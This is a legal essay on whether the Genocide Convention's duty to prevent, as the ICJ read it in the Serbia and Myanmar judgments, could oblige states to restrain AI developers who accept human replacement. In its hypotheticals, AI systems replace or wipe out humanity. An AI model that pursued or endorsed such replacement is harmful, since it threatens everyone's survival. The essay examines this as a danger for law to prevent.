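# The duty of states to prevent genocide and AI developers who accept human replacement

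## What does the Genocide Convention ask of states, and why raise it about AI developers?

The Genocide Convention is a treaty in which states agree to prevent genocide and to punish the people who commit it. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 9 December 1948, after the Holocaust, and it came into force on 12 January 1951. By March 2026 it had 153 parties, according to the encyclopedia article *Genocide Convention*. They include the United States, China and the United Kingdom, where many of the leading AI companies work.

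Disputes between states about the treaty go to the International Court of Justice ("the Court"). The Court has twice found a state in breach of the duty to prevent genocide, which is separate from the duty not to commit it. It ruled against Serbia in 2007 over the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, and against Myanmar on 19 November 2026 over the killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. David Scheffer of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) pointed out the day after the Myanmar judgment, in *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya*, that Myanmar was also the first state the Court had held responsible for committing genocide.

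The duty to prevent genocide covers the acts of private people as well as officials, so it could extend to what AI developers do. Some people who build AI have said that they accept, or would welcome, human replacement, meaning an outcome in which AI systems take humanity's place and humans die out or are killed. If bringing that about would be genocide, a developer's host state (the state on whose territory or under whose law it operates) might have a legal duty to restrain the developer.

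### The articles that matter

The Convention's central promise is in Article I, where the parties confirm that genocide is a crime under international law, in peace and in war, and "undertake to prevent and to punish" it. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that the undertaking to prevent is an obligation in its own right. It rejected the reading that "prevent" merely introduces the later articles, most of which concern criminal law, and that a state therefore does its whole duty by passing the right laws and prosecuting offenders. The Court also found that Article I implies a duty the drafters never spelled out, the duty of a state not to commit genocide itself. It reasoned that it would be paradoxical if states had to prevent genocide by others but were free to commit it through their own armies.

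Article II defines genocide as any of five acts committed with a particular intent. The acts are killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, subjecting the group to living conditions meant to destroy it physically, taking measures to stop births within it, and forcibly moving its children to another group. The Convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. The perpetrator must intend to destroy the group "as such", or at least a substantial part of it, which lawyers call specific intent.

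Specific intent is hard to prove. In the 2007 case the Court accepted that massive killings had taken place across Bosnia, mostly of Bosnian Muslims, but found the intent only at Srebrenica. In the Myanmar case six of the fifteen judges dissented because they thought aims other than destroying the Rohingya, such as forced displacement or collective punishment, could reasonably explain the violence. The online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* summarises their opinion. It is also difficult to say whether the end of all humanity fits a definition built around particular groups.

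Article III makes five acts punishable: genocide, conspiracy to commit it, direct and public incitement to commit it, attempt, and complicity. Some of these can happen before anyone has died. Incitement is the natural one to consider when a developer speaks in favour of human replacement, because it can consist of words alone, but the legal threshold is high. The Court found that Myanmar's military had spread hate speech against the Rohingya, but by 14 votes to one it did not find that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to genocide. Article IV extends punishment to private individuals as well as rulers and officials, so a company's executives are not exempt merely because they hold no public office.

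Article V obliges each party to pass the laws needed to give the Convention effect at home, with effective penalties. The Court enforces this duty too, and found by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not passed the necessary laws. Article VIII provides a political route, under which any party may call on the competent organs of the United Nations, such as the Security Council, to prevent or suppress genocide. Those organs take whatever action they think appropriate, and may decide to take none.

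Article IX gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the interpretation, application or fulfilment of the Convention, including disputes about a state's responsibility for genocide. A party to such a dispute can bring it to the Court. Some states have made reservations when joining, declaring that they do not accept this article.

Article IX also limits the Court to disputes under the Convention. In 2007 the judges said that the killings elsewhere in Bosnia might well be war crimes or crimes against humanity, but that the Court had no power to decide whether they were. Likewise, the Court could not rule under this treaty on an AI project that endangered every person alive unless the danger amounted to genocide as Article II defines it.

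A state can comply with one of these obligations and breach another. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice reached separate conclusions on the duty not to commit genocide, the duty to prevent it, incitement, the duty to punish and the duty to legislate.

### Two ways for a state to be responsible

Only states can bring a case before the Court or be defendants in one. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in that country, explains in its account of the case, *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, that the Court cannot prosecute individuals. A state's responsibility is also not criminal. A state that loses may have to stop what it is doing, promise not to repeat it, and repair the damage. The Court can find that genocide took place even if no criminal court has convicted anyone of it.

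The defendant at the International Court of Justice could only be a state, not an AI company or its chief executive, and the court would judge that state's own conduct.

A state can be responsible for genocide in two ways. Either the law treats the acts of those who committed it as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, or the state failed to prevent genocide committed by others. The Myanmar case involved both. In 2017 the country's security forces attacked Rohingya villages in northern Rakhine State and killed at least 10,000 people. Soldiers are part of the state, so the Court held that Myanmar had committed genocide. Civilians had also joined the attacks, and the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it did nothing to restrain them. Amos (2026), in *The Court Finally Said the Word*, reported from the reading of the judgment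 that Myanmar knew or should have known of a serious risk of genocide.

Now take the soldiers out of the story, and suppose that civilians had planned and carried out the attacks alone while the police looked on. Nobody could then say that Myanmar had committed genocide through its own forces. It could still have breached its duty to prevent. A private company is in the position of those civilians: it is not part of the state, and the state may nonetheless have to stop it. (The real case was easier than the imagined one. The civilians acted alongside the government's own forces, so the government could hardly plead ignorance or lack of power. A developer working on its own is some way from that.)

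Attempting instead to attribute a company's acts to a state would mean meeting strict tests, as the 2007 judgment shows. The Court found that the killers at Srebrenica were not organs of the Yugoslav state (later Serbia and Montenegro) under that state's own law. It also found that they did not depend on the state so completely that they were merely its instruments, since the Bosnian Serb leadership had real autonomy. Last, it asked whether Belgrade had given instructions for the massacre, or had directed or effectively controlled the particular operations in which it took place. General influence over the Bosnian Serb army was not enough, and the Court found no such instructions or control.

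Belgrade gave the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial help, and even paid some of their officers' salaries, yet this did not turn their acts into acts of the state. Government contracts, subsidies or cheap electricity will therefore not do so for an AI company. The company's acts could count as the state's if the government ran the AI project itself or ordered the very act in question. Under the general law of state responsibility, the same is true of private firms that the law has given governmental powers, such as a contractor that guards prisoners. An ordinary commercial developer falls under none of these exceptions.

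A state can also be responsible for complicity, which is easily confused with failure to prevent. A state is complicit when its officials, or others whose acts count as its own, help the killers while they know, or should know, of the killers' specific intent. In 2007 the Court did not find Serbia complicit, because nobody had conclusively shown that Serbia's government learned of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when the Bosnian Serb commanders made it. The Court still found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, because that required only that Serbia should have been aware of a serious risk. A host state that gave a developer money or computing power might also face a complicity claim, but the claimant would have to show much more about what the government knew than for a failure to prevent.

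The standard of proof also differs. In 2007 the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had been committed and that it was attributable to the state. For the charge of failing to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty, in keeping with the seriousness of the charge.

### The question in its strongest form

Suppose the head of a private AI company says publicly, repeatedly and in earnest that AI should replace humanity. The company is building systems that might be able to bring this about. The government of the country where it operates has read the statements and seen the technical evidence, and it has the legal power to inspect or close the laboratory. Nobody has been harmed yet. Must the government stop the company?

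"Must" here means that a government that chose not to restrain such a company would be breaking international law. Plenty of governments could restrain it if they chose to, and there may be excellent policy reasons for doing so. The example is deliberately extreme. Many developers warn that AI might cause human extinction and say they are working to avoid it, which is very different from wanting it. Some who accept replacement may expect it to come gradually, without any killing. A future in which humans lose control over AI but go on living is not human replacement, however bad it might be.

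For another state to win a case against the host state under the Genocide Convention, all of the following would have to hold:

1. There is a risk of genocide in the legal sense, with a protected group, an act from Article II, and someone who has the specific intent.
2. The risk is serious.
3. The host state knows of the risk, or should know of it.
4. The host state has the capacity to influence the developer, through law, territory, money or political ties.
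5. The host state fails to take the measures reasonably available to it.
6. There is a forum, meaning a court or other body with the power to hear the complaint.

A state that meets the first five conditions has broken the law, whether or not the sixth is met. Without the sixth, no one can take the state to court, so it may never have to answer for the breach. The fourth condition looks the easiest to satisfy, since a company's offices, staff and data centres are usually within reach of the host state's police and regulators. Other states might have influence too, such as those that supply the company's chips. The duty extends beyond a state's borders, and Serbia breached it over a massacre in another country. The first condition looks the hardest to satisfy, because the list of protected groups does not include humanity as a whole. The following sections cover the conditions in turn.

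In 2007 the Court said that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide had taken place. That rule would have made the duty useless in court against human replacement, because nobody would be left to bring a claim by the time one became possible. According to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026), the Court now recognises, in the Myanmar judgment, that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide.

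## What did the Court decide about prevention in Bosnia v. Serbia?

Bosnia and Herzegovina brought its case on 20 March 1993 against what was then the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. By the time the Court gave its judgment on 26 February 2007, Serbia was the only defendant left. Bosnia mainly argued that the atrocities of the whole war, from 1992 to 1995, made up a single genocide and that Belgrade was responsible for all of it. The Court rejected that argument. Its central finding against Serbia was that Belgrade had done nothing to stop the Srebrenica massacre, which lasted a few days.

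The International Court of Justice's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), has 471 paragraphs, and fourteen of them (425 to 438) contain the reasoning on prevention. Anyone arguing that a host state must restrain an AI developer would have to start from the tests in those paragraphs and any changes the Myanmar judgment has made to them.

### Srebrenica and the Bosnian Serb army

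In July 1995, Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, was a Muslim enclave nominally protected by Dutch UN troops. The Bosnian Serb army captured it on 11 July, and within a day or two the army's Main Staff decided to kill the adult Muslim men. More than 7,000 were killed, most of them between 13 and 16 July. The Court found that the Main Staff meant to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica, who were part of the larger group of Bosnian Muslims, and that the killings were genocide.

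The army that did this had grown out of the Yugoslav army. In May 1992 Belgrade withdrew the soldiers who did not come from Bosnia. The Bosnian Serb soldiers stayed with their equipment and became the army of Republika Srpska, a state that the Bosnian Serbs had declared and that never won international recognition. Bosnia's lawyers said that a personnel office in Belgrade still handled the pay, promotions and pensions of about 1,800 of its officers. Serbia replied that this was a small share of the army's roughly 14,000 officers. A general who testified for Bosnia cited figures that Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, had presented in April 1995. According to those figures, 42.2 per cent of the army's infantry ammunition was old Yugoslav stock, and Belgrade's army had supplied another 47 per cent of what it needed.

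Serbia generally denied arming the Bosnian Serbs, and the Court did not rule on every figure. But it found that withdrawing Belgrade's support would have greatly constrained what the Bosnian Serb leaders could do (paragraph 241). Belgrade therefore had leverage over them, which mattered a good deal to the Court's decision on prevention.

Serbia's leverage did not make the massacre its own act. Bosnia had asked the Court to apply the looser "overall control" test of attribution, which the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in the case of Duško Tadić. Under that test, general control over the Bosnian Serb army would have been enough. The Court refused because it thought the test would make states responsible for conduct that was not really theirs. It applied a stricter test, which required either instructions or effective control, and the evidence suggested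 there had been neither. A Dutch historical institute had concluded in 2002 that Belgrade knew of the planned attack on the town, but it found nothing to suggest that Yugoslav personnel had helped prepare the executions.

Because the Court kept attribution so strict, the duty to prevent has to do most of the work wherever the dangerous people are not the state's own. The International Court of Justice listed the votes judge by judge in its press release on the case:

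| Finding | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| The Court has jurisdiction | 10–5 | Ranjeva, Shi, Koroma, Skotnikov, Kreća |
| Serbia did not commit genocide | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
| Serbia did not conspire to commit genocide or incite it | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |
| Serbia was not complicit | 11–4 | Al-Khasawneh, Keith, Bennouna, Mahiou |
| Serbia failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica | 12–3 | Tomka, Skotnikov, Kreća |
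| Serbia failed to hand Mladić over for trial | 14–1 | Kreća |
| Serbia disobeyed the Court's orders of 1993 | 13–2 | Skotnikov, Kreća |
| No compensation for failing to prevent or for disobeying the orders | 13–2 | Al-Khasawneh, Mahiou |

Bosnia had chosen Judge Mahiou for this case and Serbia had chosen Judge Kreća, as parties may do when they have no national on the bench. Excluding their votes, the Court ruled against Serbia on prevention by 11 to 2 and for Serbia on complicity by 10 to 3.

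### What the duty requires

A state still has a duty to prevent genocide after it refers the matter to the United Nations. The Court said in paragraph 427 that even when the Security Council or another UN organ has taken up a matter, each state must keep doing what it can, while respecting the UN Charter and any decisions those organs have made.

The Court defined the duty to prevent genocide mostly in paragraph 430. It is an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must try by all reasonable means to prevent genocide but need not succeed. A state is in breach if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing the genocide. The standard of care is due diligence, which judges assess case by case, so the Court did not list steps that every state must take.

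How much a state must do depends above all on its capacity to influence people who are likely to commit genocide or already committing it. The Court said that this capacity varies greatly between states and depends, among other things, on the state's distance from the events and the strength of political and other links between its authorities and the main actors. Two states with the same information can therefore be required to do very different amounts. For example, in July 1995 Canada had the same treaty obligation as Serbia but few ways of putting pressure on Mladić.

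By these measures a host state is very close to a developer, which operates on the state's territory and depends on local law for almost everything it does, from holding property to enforcing contracts. Belgrade had influence because it paid and supplied the Bosnian Serbs, whereas a host state would usually have influence as a regulator. The Court's wording seems broad enough to cover both.

A state's influence also depends on the law, since every state may act only within the limits of international law. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, found this part of the paragraph rather obscure. It could mean that a state owes more on its own territory than elsewhere, but the remarks about distance and political links already imply that. Gattini thought the Court more likely wanted to stress the limits on what states may do, with the long dispute over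 armed humanitarian intervention in mind. On that reading, the duty to prevent would not entitle a state to bomb another country's data centres. A host state that works through its own inspectors and courts would rarely reach those limits.

Serbia claimed that it had been powerless. The Court held that a state cannot escape responsibility by claiming, or even proving, that its best efforts would have failed. Such a claim is generally hard to prove. More importantly, several states that each did their part might together have prevented a genocide that one state could not have prevented alone.

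That reasoning bears directly on a common argument against restraining AI developers, which is that somebody in another country would build the same system anyway. Assume for the moment that the danger is one the Convention covers. The host state could not then defend itself by saying that developers abroad would have carried on, because their host states have the same duty, and the combined effort might have worked. (The argument is not worthless. Only measures that might have contributed to prevention count, so a state need not take steps that are plainly futile. But the bar is low.)

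According to paragraph 431, the duty to act arises at the instant when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, if the state has means likely to deter people suspected of preparing genocide, or reasonably suspected of harbouring specific intent, it must use those means as far as circumstances permit. A government therefore does not have to wait until it can prove anyone's intent. The Court added that a state breaches the duty only if genocide, or a related act such as attempt, follows. It revisited this limit in the Myanmar case.

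As the Court worded it, the duty seems to begin only when a state knows of the risk and has some means of deterrence. Forlati (2011), in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, objected that the requirement of means has no basis in the text of the Convention and gives states another excuse for inaction. On this view, knowledge of the risk should be enough to trigger the duty, and influence should only determine what the state then has to do. Forlati found support in the Court's order of April 1993, in which the Court referred to a grave risk and then to a clear obligation to do everything possible. I think this is the better reading, since even a state with little influence can raise the alarm, but the choice makes little difference for a host state with police and regulators.

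### The line between complicity and failure to prevent

The Court did not find Serbia complicit in the massacre, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it. Paragraph 432 explains the difference. Complicity requires giving aid or assistance to the killers, while a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide by failing to act, even if it never gave the killers anything.

Complicity also requires more knowledge than a failure to prevent does. An accomplice must know that genocide is coming or under way, not merely that there is a serious risk of it, and the aid it gives from then on must have enabled or eased the crime. The Court had little doubt that the killers used resources they had because of Serbia's general policy of aid. But the Main Staff made its decision only shortly before carrying it out, and Belgrade may not have heard of it in time. The Court did not find Serbia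 complicit because this knowledge was not proved, so it never decided whether an accomplice must also share the killers' specific intent.

Gattini was not fully convinced, because many national criminal law systems allow a person to be an accomplice by omission and generally set a higher threshold of liability for omissions than for acts. The Court did the opposite. The votes also suggest that the middle position was uncomfortable. Judges Keith and Bennouna voted against Serbia on both claims, and Judges Tomka and Skotnikov voted in its favor on both.

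Still, the distinction makes sense in principle. A government can know that a massacre is likely without knowing that anyone has decided to commit one, and if the duty to prevent began only after that decision, it would nearly always begin too late. But it is hard to prove what a government knew in the few days that mattered.

### What Belgrade knew and what it could have done

The Court first found, in paragraph 434, that Belgrade had influence over the Bosnian Serbs unlike that of any other party to the Convention, because of the political, military and financial links between them. Those links had weakened somewhat by July 1995 but were still very close.

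The Court then turned to its own earlier orders. On 8 April 1993, nineteen days after Bosnia filed its case, it had ordered provisional measures, which are binding orders it can make before deciding a case. Yugoslavia had to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. It also had to ensure that armed units it might direct or support, and any people subject to its "control, direction or influence", did not commit it. The Court repeated the order that September. In 2007 it drew attention to the word "influence", which showed that the order covered people whose acts were not attributable to Yugoslavia.

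Gattini thought the Court had felt it necessary to rely on these orders, as a stricter obligation that applied to Serbia in particular. If so, the ruling would be a weaker precedent against states under no such order, which would normally include the host state of an AI developer. But the judgment gives some support to a broader reading. The Court said that obeying the orders and preventing genocide were in principle separate issues, and in reaching its conclusion in paragraph 438, it relied on Belgrade's influence and information without mentioning the orders again.

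The Court said that the authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. It cited a visit on 14 July by Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, who pressed the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to let the Red Cross register the prisoners from Srebrenica. It also cited the American general Wesley Clark, who testified that he later asked Milošević how he could have allowed the killings. According to Clark, Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić "not to do this, but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this, but the Court still treated his remarks to Mladić as a sign that he knew the dangers. It added that he was fully aware of the hatred between Serbs and Muslims in the area.

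Gattini doubted that knowing about old hatreds is the same as knowing of a real and present danger, especially as the Court accepted that there was no plan for genocide before about 12 July. If the hatred is left out, only Belgrade's conduct after the killing started counts, a period of roughly four days. But the same article cites the British diplomat David Owen, who recalled that Milošević, fearing a bloodbath, had helped to dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993. This supports the Court, because it suggests that two years earlier Belgrade had foreseen the danger and been able to do something about it.

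Serbia did not show that it had taken any initiative in 1995 to use its influence. The Court said that Serbia's claim to have been powerless was hard to reconcile with its known influence over the Bosnian Serb army. But the Court did not say what Serbia should have done, and the judges who wrote separately disagreed about whether anything would have helped. Judges Shi and Koroma pointed to a Security Council resolution of 12 July that demanded the withdrawal of the Bosnian Serb forces, and thought Serbia had blatantly missed this opportunity. Judge Tomka concluded from the facts that the Serbian authorities could not have prevented the massacre. Gattini suggested cutting off money or imposing sanctions, but doubted that either would have taken effect fast enough.

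Because Serbia had done nothing, the Court could find a breach without deciding how much would have been enough. The 2007 judgment therefore offers little guidance on when partial measures amount to a breach. This limits its use in the case of AI developers, because a host state would probably have taken some measures, such as publishing safety guidelines or asking a company for test results.

The Court said it was sufficient that Serbia had the means to act and "manifestly refrained from using them". Forlati read this as limiting responsibility to manifest breaches, and asked why. The Court had set no such threshold in 2005, when it found that Uganda had failed to prevent abuses in the part of Congo it occupied. If "manifestly" does raise the threshold, a government that has made a visible but inadequate effort may be fairly safe from being held responsible.

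### Why Serbia paid nothing

A state that breaks international law must normally undo the consequences as far as possible, and pay compensation where it cannot. In paragraph 462, the Court said it could find a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's inaction and the harm only if it could conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would in fact have been averted had Serbia done its duty. It could not conclude this, so Serbia did not have to pay compensation.

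The Court therefore found Serbia in breach because the measures it neglected might have helped, but would have awarded compensation only if those measures would have worked. Serbia's argument that the massacre would have happened anyway was irrelevant to the breach but decisive as to whether it had to pay. The Court gave Bosnia a formal declaration that Serbia had failed in its duty, which it considered appropriate satisfaction. It refused to order guarantees that Serbia would not repeat the breach, or symbolic compensation for Serbia's disobedience to the 1993 orders.

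Gattini called this reasoning self-defeating. The Court had said that the duty is breached only when genocide occurs, so it seemed odd to find that Serbia's omission was a breach and then deny that it had any causal link with the genocide. Serbia's inaction was not the only cause of the deaths, but it could still have been one of them. A firmer stance from Belgrade might have changed how the massacre unfolded or how many people died. The Court asked only whether all of the damage was due to Serbia, when it could have asked whether some of it was.

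The objection to the all-or-nothing approach seems right, but the charge of contradiction is less persuasive, because a state can break a duty to try even when trying might have failed. Bosnia's own conduct also partly explains the outcome. Its lawyers had said that a declaration was the natural remedy for this particular breach, and its final submissions sought money only for genocide and the related acts, claims that it lost. Gattini thought the Court could still have been more imaginative, for example by having Serbia finance rehabilitation or documentation centres for the survivors.

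An older precedent points the other way. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible for damage and deaths from mines in its waters because of its grave omissions, without finding that Albania had laid them. Gattini observed that the Court could have distinguished that case from Serbia's on the ground that the massacre did not take place on Serbian territory. A developer's laboratory, by contrast, is on the host state's territory. If it caused harm short of extinction, the injured states might have a better claim to compensation than Bosnia had, although they would still need to show that the host state's omission contributed to the harm.

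### Influence in place of jurisdiction

The broadest criticism concerns the link between a state and the people it must restrain. Traditionally that link was jurisdiction, which depends largely on control of territory, and both sides had argued on roughly that basis. Bosnia's lawyers accepted that the duty to prevent genocide abroad depended on how far a state effectively controlled the foreign territory. One of Serbia's lawyers warned that applying the Convention abroad without any limit would be "chaotic and extra-legal". The Court instead made responsibility depend on influence. Gattini called this audacious and considered the new concept much vaguer than the old one.

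Governments might understandably worry about the judgment. Most large states have some influence over most wars, and the Court did not say how much influence is enough to put them at risk of losing a case. In 1993 Bosnia had seriously considered suing other states, including the United Kingdom, for failing to prevent the genocide. Judge Skotnikov complained that the Court had introduced an initiative of its own, which neither party had asked for, instead of interpreting the Convention according to customary law. Gattini thought this criticism might go too far, but agreed that most of the Court's arguments looked conveniently tailored to the case in front of it.

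Forlati defended the wider reach. It may well depart from what the drafters intended, but a duty that stopped at the border would have left a significant gap in the Convention. Srebrenica shows the gap, since the killings took place outside the territory of the state with the most influence over the killers.

A developer's host state cannot gain much from this dispute, because the company is within its jurisdiction on the traditional view and within its influence on the Court's view. The dispute matters far more for a foreign government whose only connection with the developer is through domestic companies that sell it chips or domestic investors who own its shares.

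The Court limited its reasoning on prevention to the Genocide Convention. In paragraph 429 it named other treaties that oblige states to prevent certain acts, including the conventions against torture and terrorist bombings, and said that the content of the duty depends on each treaty's wording and the acts to be prevented. It also declined to decide whether states have a general duty, outside such treaties, to stop others from violating basic rules of international law. A lawyer applying the influence test to an AI developer under a different treaty would have to find support for it in that treaty's terms.

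## Can a state breach the duty before any genocide happens?

In 2007 the Court essentially answered no. A state that learns of a serious risk of genocide must act at once, but if it does nothing and no genocide follows, it has not breached the duty to prevent. Under that rule, the host state of an AI developer could ignore years of warnings without breaching the Convention until somebody began to carry out the crime. The Myanmar judgment may have changed this, but how much is less clear, partly because the genocide had already happened when The Gambia sued.

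### The 2007 rule

In paragraph 431 of the Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state can breach the duty only once someone begins to commit genocide or another act listed in Article III. The duty itself starts earlier, because the Court thought it would be "absurd" for a duty to prevent killing to start only when the killing does.

The Court relied on Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility to determine when a breach occurs. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed these articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. Under Article 14(3), a state that must prevent a given event breaches its obligation when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. For example, if a state must keep a factory's fumes from harming a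 neighboring country, the breach begins when the fumes do harm and ends when the harm stops.

Serbia's duty to act to prevent genocide at Srebrenica arose by the time the enclave fell at the latest, but Serbia did not breach it until the killing began a day or two later. If the Bosnian Serb commanders had taken the town and then let the prisoners go, Serbia would not have breached the duty at all, even though its government would have done nothing during the same dangerous days.

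The rule also narrowed the case, because the Court had found genocide only at Srebrenica and so examined Serbia's efforts at prevention only there. Even if Serbia had good reason to fear genocide elsewhere in Bosnia in 1992 or 1993 and did nothing to prevent it, the Court could not count that against it.

### Conduct or result

This rule is hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the duty is an obligation of conduct. If the law requires effort, a state that makes none would seem to breach it whether or not genocide follows. In *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result* (EJIL: Talk!, 2019), Marco Longobardo pointed out inconsistencies in the Court's treatment of genocide as a precondition for breach.

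Under the 2007 rule, luck can determine whether a government can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide. Two governments might receive the same warning about similar laboratories, each run by people who want to use AI to wipe out an ethnic group, and file it away. If one laboratory succeeds and the other goes bankrupt before building anything, only the government warned about the successful laboratory can be responsible, even though both behaved identically.

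Under the 2007 judgment, a state breaches the duty only if it makes too little effort and a genocide happens. This is odd but not contradictory. Some rules in domestic law don't require harm, so a driver who speeds down an empty street commits an offence without hitting anyone. Negligence works more like the 2007 judgment, because a pedestrian can usually sue a careless driver only after suffering some damage, and the court still judges how carefully the driver drove.

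A court has decent reasons to require that a genocide take place before it finds a breach. Judges can investigate a massacre that took place much more reliably than one that might have. Governments fairly often accuse each other of planning atrocities, and if inaction alone were enough, each accusation could become a lawsuit against every state with some influence over the accused. A state could also lose a case over a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

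The argument against the 2007 rule rests on the purpose of the duty. If the Court can find a breach only after genocide has begun, its judgments can punish neglect but can do little to end it. A ruling is most needed against a state that is ignoring a warning now, but the rule gives that state a complete defence until genocide begins, when a ruling can no longer prevent it.

Article 14(3) does not clearly settle the matter. It applies to obligations to prevent "a given event", and one could argue that this does not cover a duty merely to try. The ordinary rule would then apply, and a state would be in breach as soon as it failed to do what the duty requires. But most duties of prevention in international law are duties to try, so this reading would leave Article 14(3) with very little to govern. A better argument is that the Commission's articles are general rules, which give way where a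 particular treaty requires something different. Whether the Genocide Convention does so depends on how one reads Article I, and its text contains nothing about when a breach occurs.

### Offences that come before the killing

The 2007 rule is somewhat less strict than it first appears. The Court began paragraph 431 by stating that a state can be responsible "only if genocide was actually committed", but it then treated the other acts in Article III as sufficient too. Some of those acts require no deaths. A conspiracy, for example, is complete once people agree to commit genocide.

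Suppose two executives agree to release an AI system in order to destroy a particular people, and their government has ample warning but does nothing. On a straightforward reading of paragraph 431, the government is in breach from the time of the agreement, even if the system was unfinished or another country's police later seized it.

The International Court of Justice has never decided a case on the basis that a state failed to prevent a lesser act, such as conspiracy or incitement to commit genocide. In 2007 it found that genocide itself had taken place at Srebrenica, so it did not need to rely on the lesser acts. These acts would also be hard to apply to most developers who accept human replacement, because expecting humanity to die out, and not minding, does not amount to agreeing with others to destroy a protected group or calling on the public to do so.

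The 2007 rule does not cover the period when a government has good grounds to suspect specific intent but nobody has yet committed an offence under Article III, or nobody can prove that anyone has. A founder who intends to destroy a group may work alone and keep the aim secret, and several founders may have an understanding that they never put in writing. Their government already has a duty to act, because that duty requires only reasonable suspicion. Whether the government can also be in breach at this point depends on what the Court has now decided about serious risk.

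### What the Court found against Myanmar

In the Myanmar judgment, the International Court of Justice spent eighteen paragraphs (471 to 488) on whether Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide. It spent 164 on whether Myanmar had committed genocide itself.

The finding on prevention concerned the civilians who acted alongside the security forces, and Myanmar also failed to punish them, according to IIMM. The killings at Inn Din, one of the villages covered in the judgment, are an example of such joint action. Security forces and Buddhist villagers killed ten Rohingya men there in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

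No state had previously lost a case at the Court for failing to prevent genocide by people within its borders. Serbia's breach concerned a massacre across its border. The ruling therefore removes any serious doubt that the duty covers private people on a state's own territory.

In other respects, the finding is similar to the one against Serbia. According to Amos, the trigger was the same as in 2007. Myanmar, like Serbia, had done nothing, so a host state that had taken some weak measures against a developer could argue that neither case resembles its own.

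The judges split nine to six on prevention, and by the same margin on whether Myanmar had committed genocide. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic named the six dissenters on the second question as Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress. Of all the judges, only Tomka and Abraham had also decided the Srebrenica case, where they voted opposite ways on prevention.

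It would be a mistake to treat the vote on prevention as a vote on the timing of breach. The joint dissenters did not think that anyone had proved an intent to destroy the Rohingya. Under the 2007 rule, a judge who finds no genocide must also reject a claim of failure to prevent it, however loud the warnings were. If serious risk were enough by itself, the two questions would come apart, because a judge could think that genocide was a serious risk in 2017 without being convinced that it took place. One might then expect a dissenter or two to join the majority on prevention. The identical margins suggest that nobody did, which is weak evidence that the judges still saw the claims as linked. (It is only weak evidence, because the dissenters may have thought that the risk was not serious either.)

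### Is a serious risk now enough?

Niko Pavlopoulos, writing two weeks after the judgment, reads it to mean that a serious risk of genocide is now enough for a breach. If that reading is right, the judgment is a real departure from the Court's position in 2007.

The reasoning of the 2007 judgment offers a good deal of support for such a change. Because the duty applies before any genocide happens and requires only effort, the outcome was already irrelevant to whether a state behaved properly. Making it irrelevant to whether the state broke the law takes only one more step, and only the general rule in Article 14(3) stopped the Court from taking that step in 2007.

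However, "breach at the stage of serious risk" could be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, there is no breach unless a genocide happens, but the breach then dates from the day the state should have acted rather than from the first killing. Serbia's breach would have begun a few days earlier. On the broader reading, a state that ignores a serious risk is in breach even if no genocide follows. Pavlopoulos's wording fits the broader reading better, and only that reading would help a claimant who wants to stop a dangerous AI project before it hurts anyone.

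The main argument for a cautious reading is that the facts of the Myanmar case did not force the Court to choose. Civilians had taken part in a genocide, the government had not restrained them, and Myanmar would have lost under the 2007 rule as well. Lawyers give less weight to a statement that a court did not need in order to reach its result, and future respondents will certainly argue that any remark about serious risk was such a statement. The Court's judgments formally bind only the parties to the case. In practice the Court follows its earlier decisions unless it sees good reason not to, but this practice also supports paragraph 431, which the Court stated as a rule and used to limit the case against Serbia.

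The majority's approach to the rest of the case is another reason for caution. Milanovic wrote on EJIL: Talk! that the majority had followed the earlier genocide judgments, but that its fidelity was "at times skin-deep" because it applied the old tests for intent and evidence more flexibly. He was not discussing prevention, but judges who prefer to keep the old wording and loosen its application seem more likely to have adjusted the 2007 rule than to have discarded it. Milanovic also pointed out that changes in the court's membership will affect the pending genocide cases, and a nine-to-six majority could disappear after a few elections.

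Pavlopoulos's reading seems plausible and the better rule in principle, but it is not yet safe to rely on. A state suing the host of an AI developer could cite the 2026 judgment to argue that failing to act on a serious risk is already a breach. But the Court ruled against Serbia and Myanmar years after the victims had died, and the suing state could not cite any case in which the Court found a breach when no genocide had occurred.

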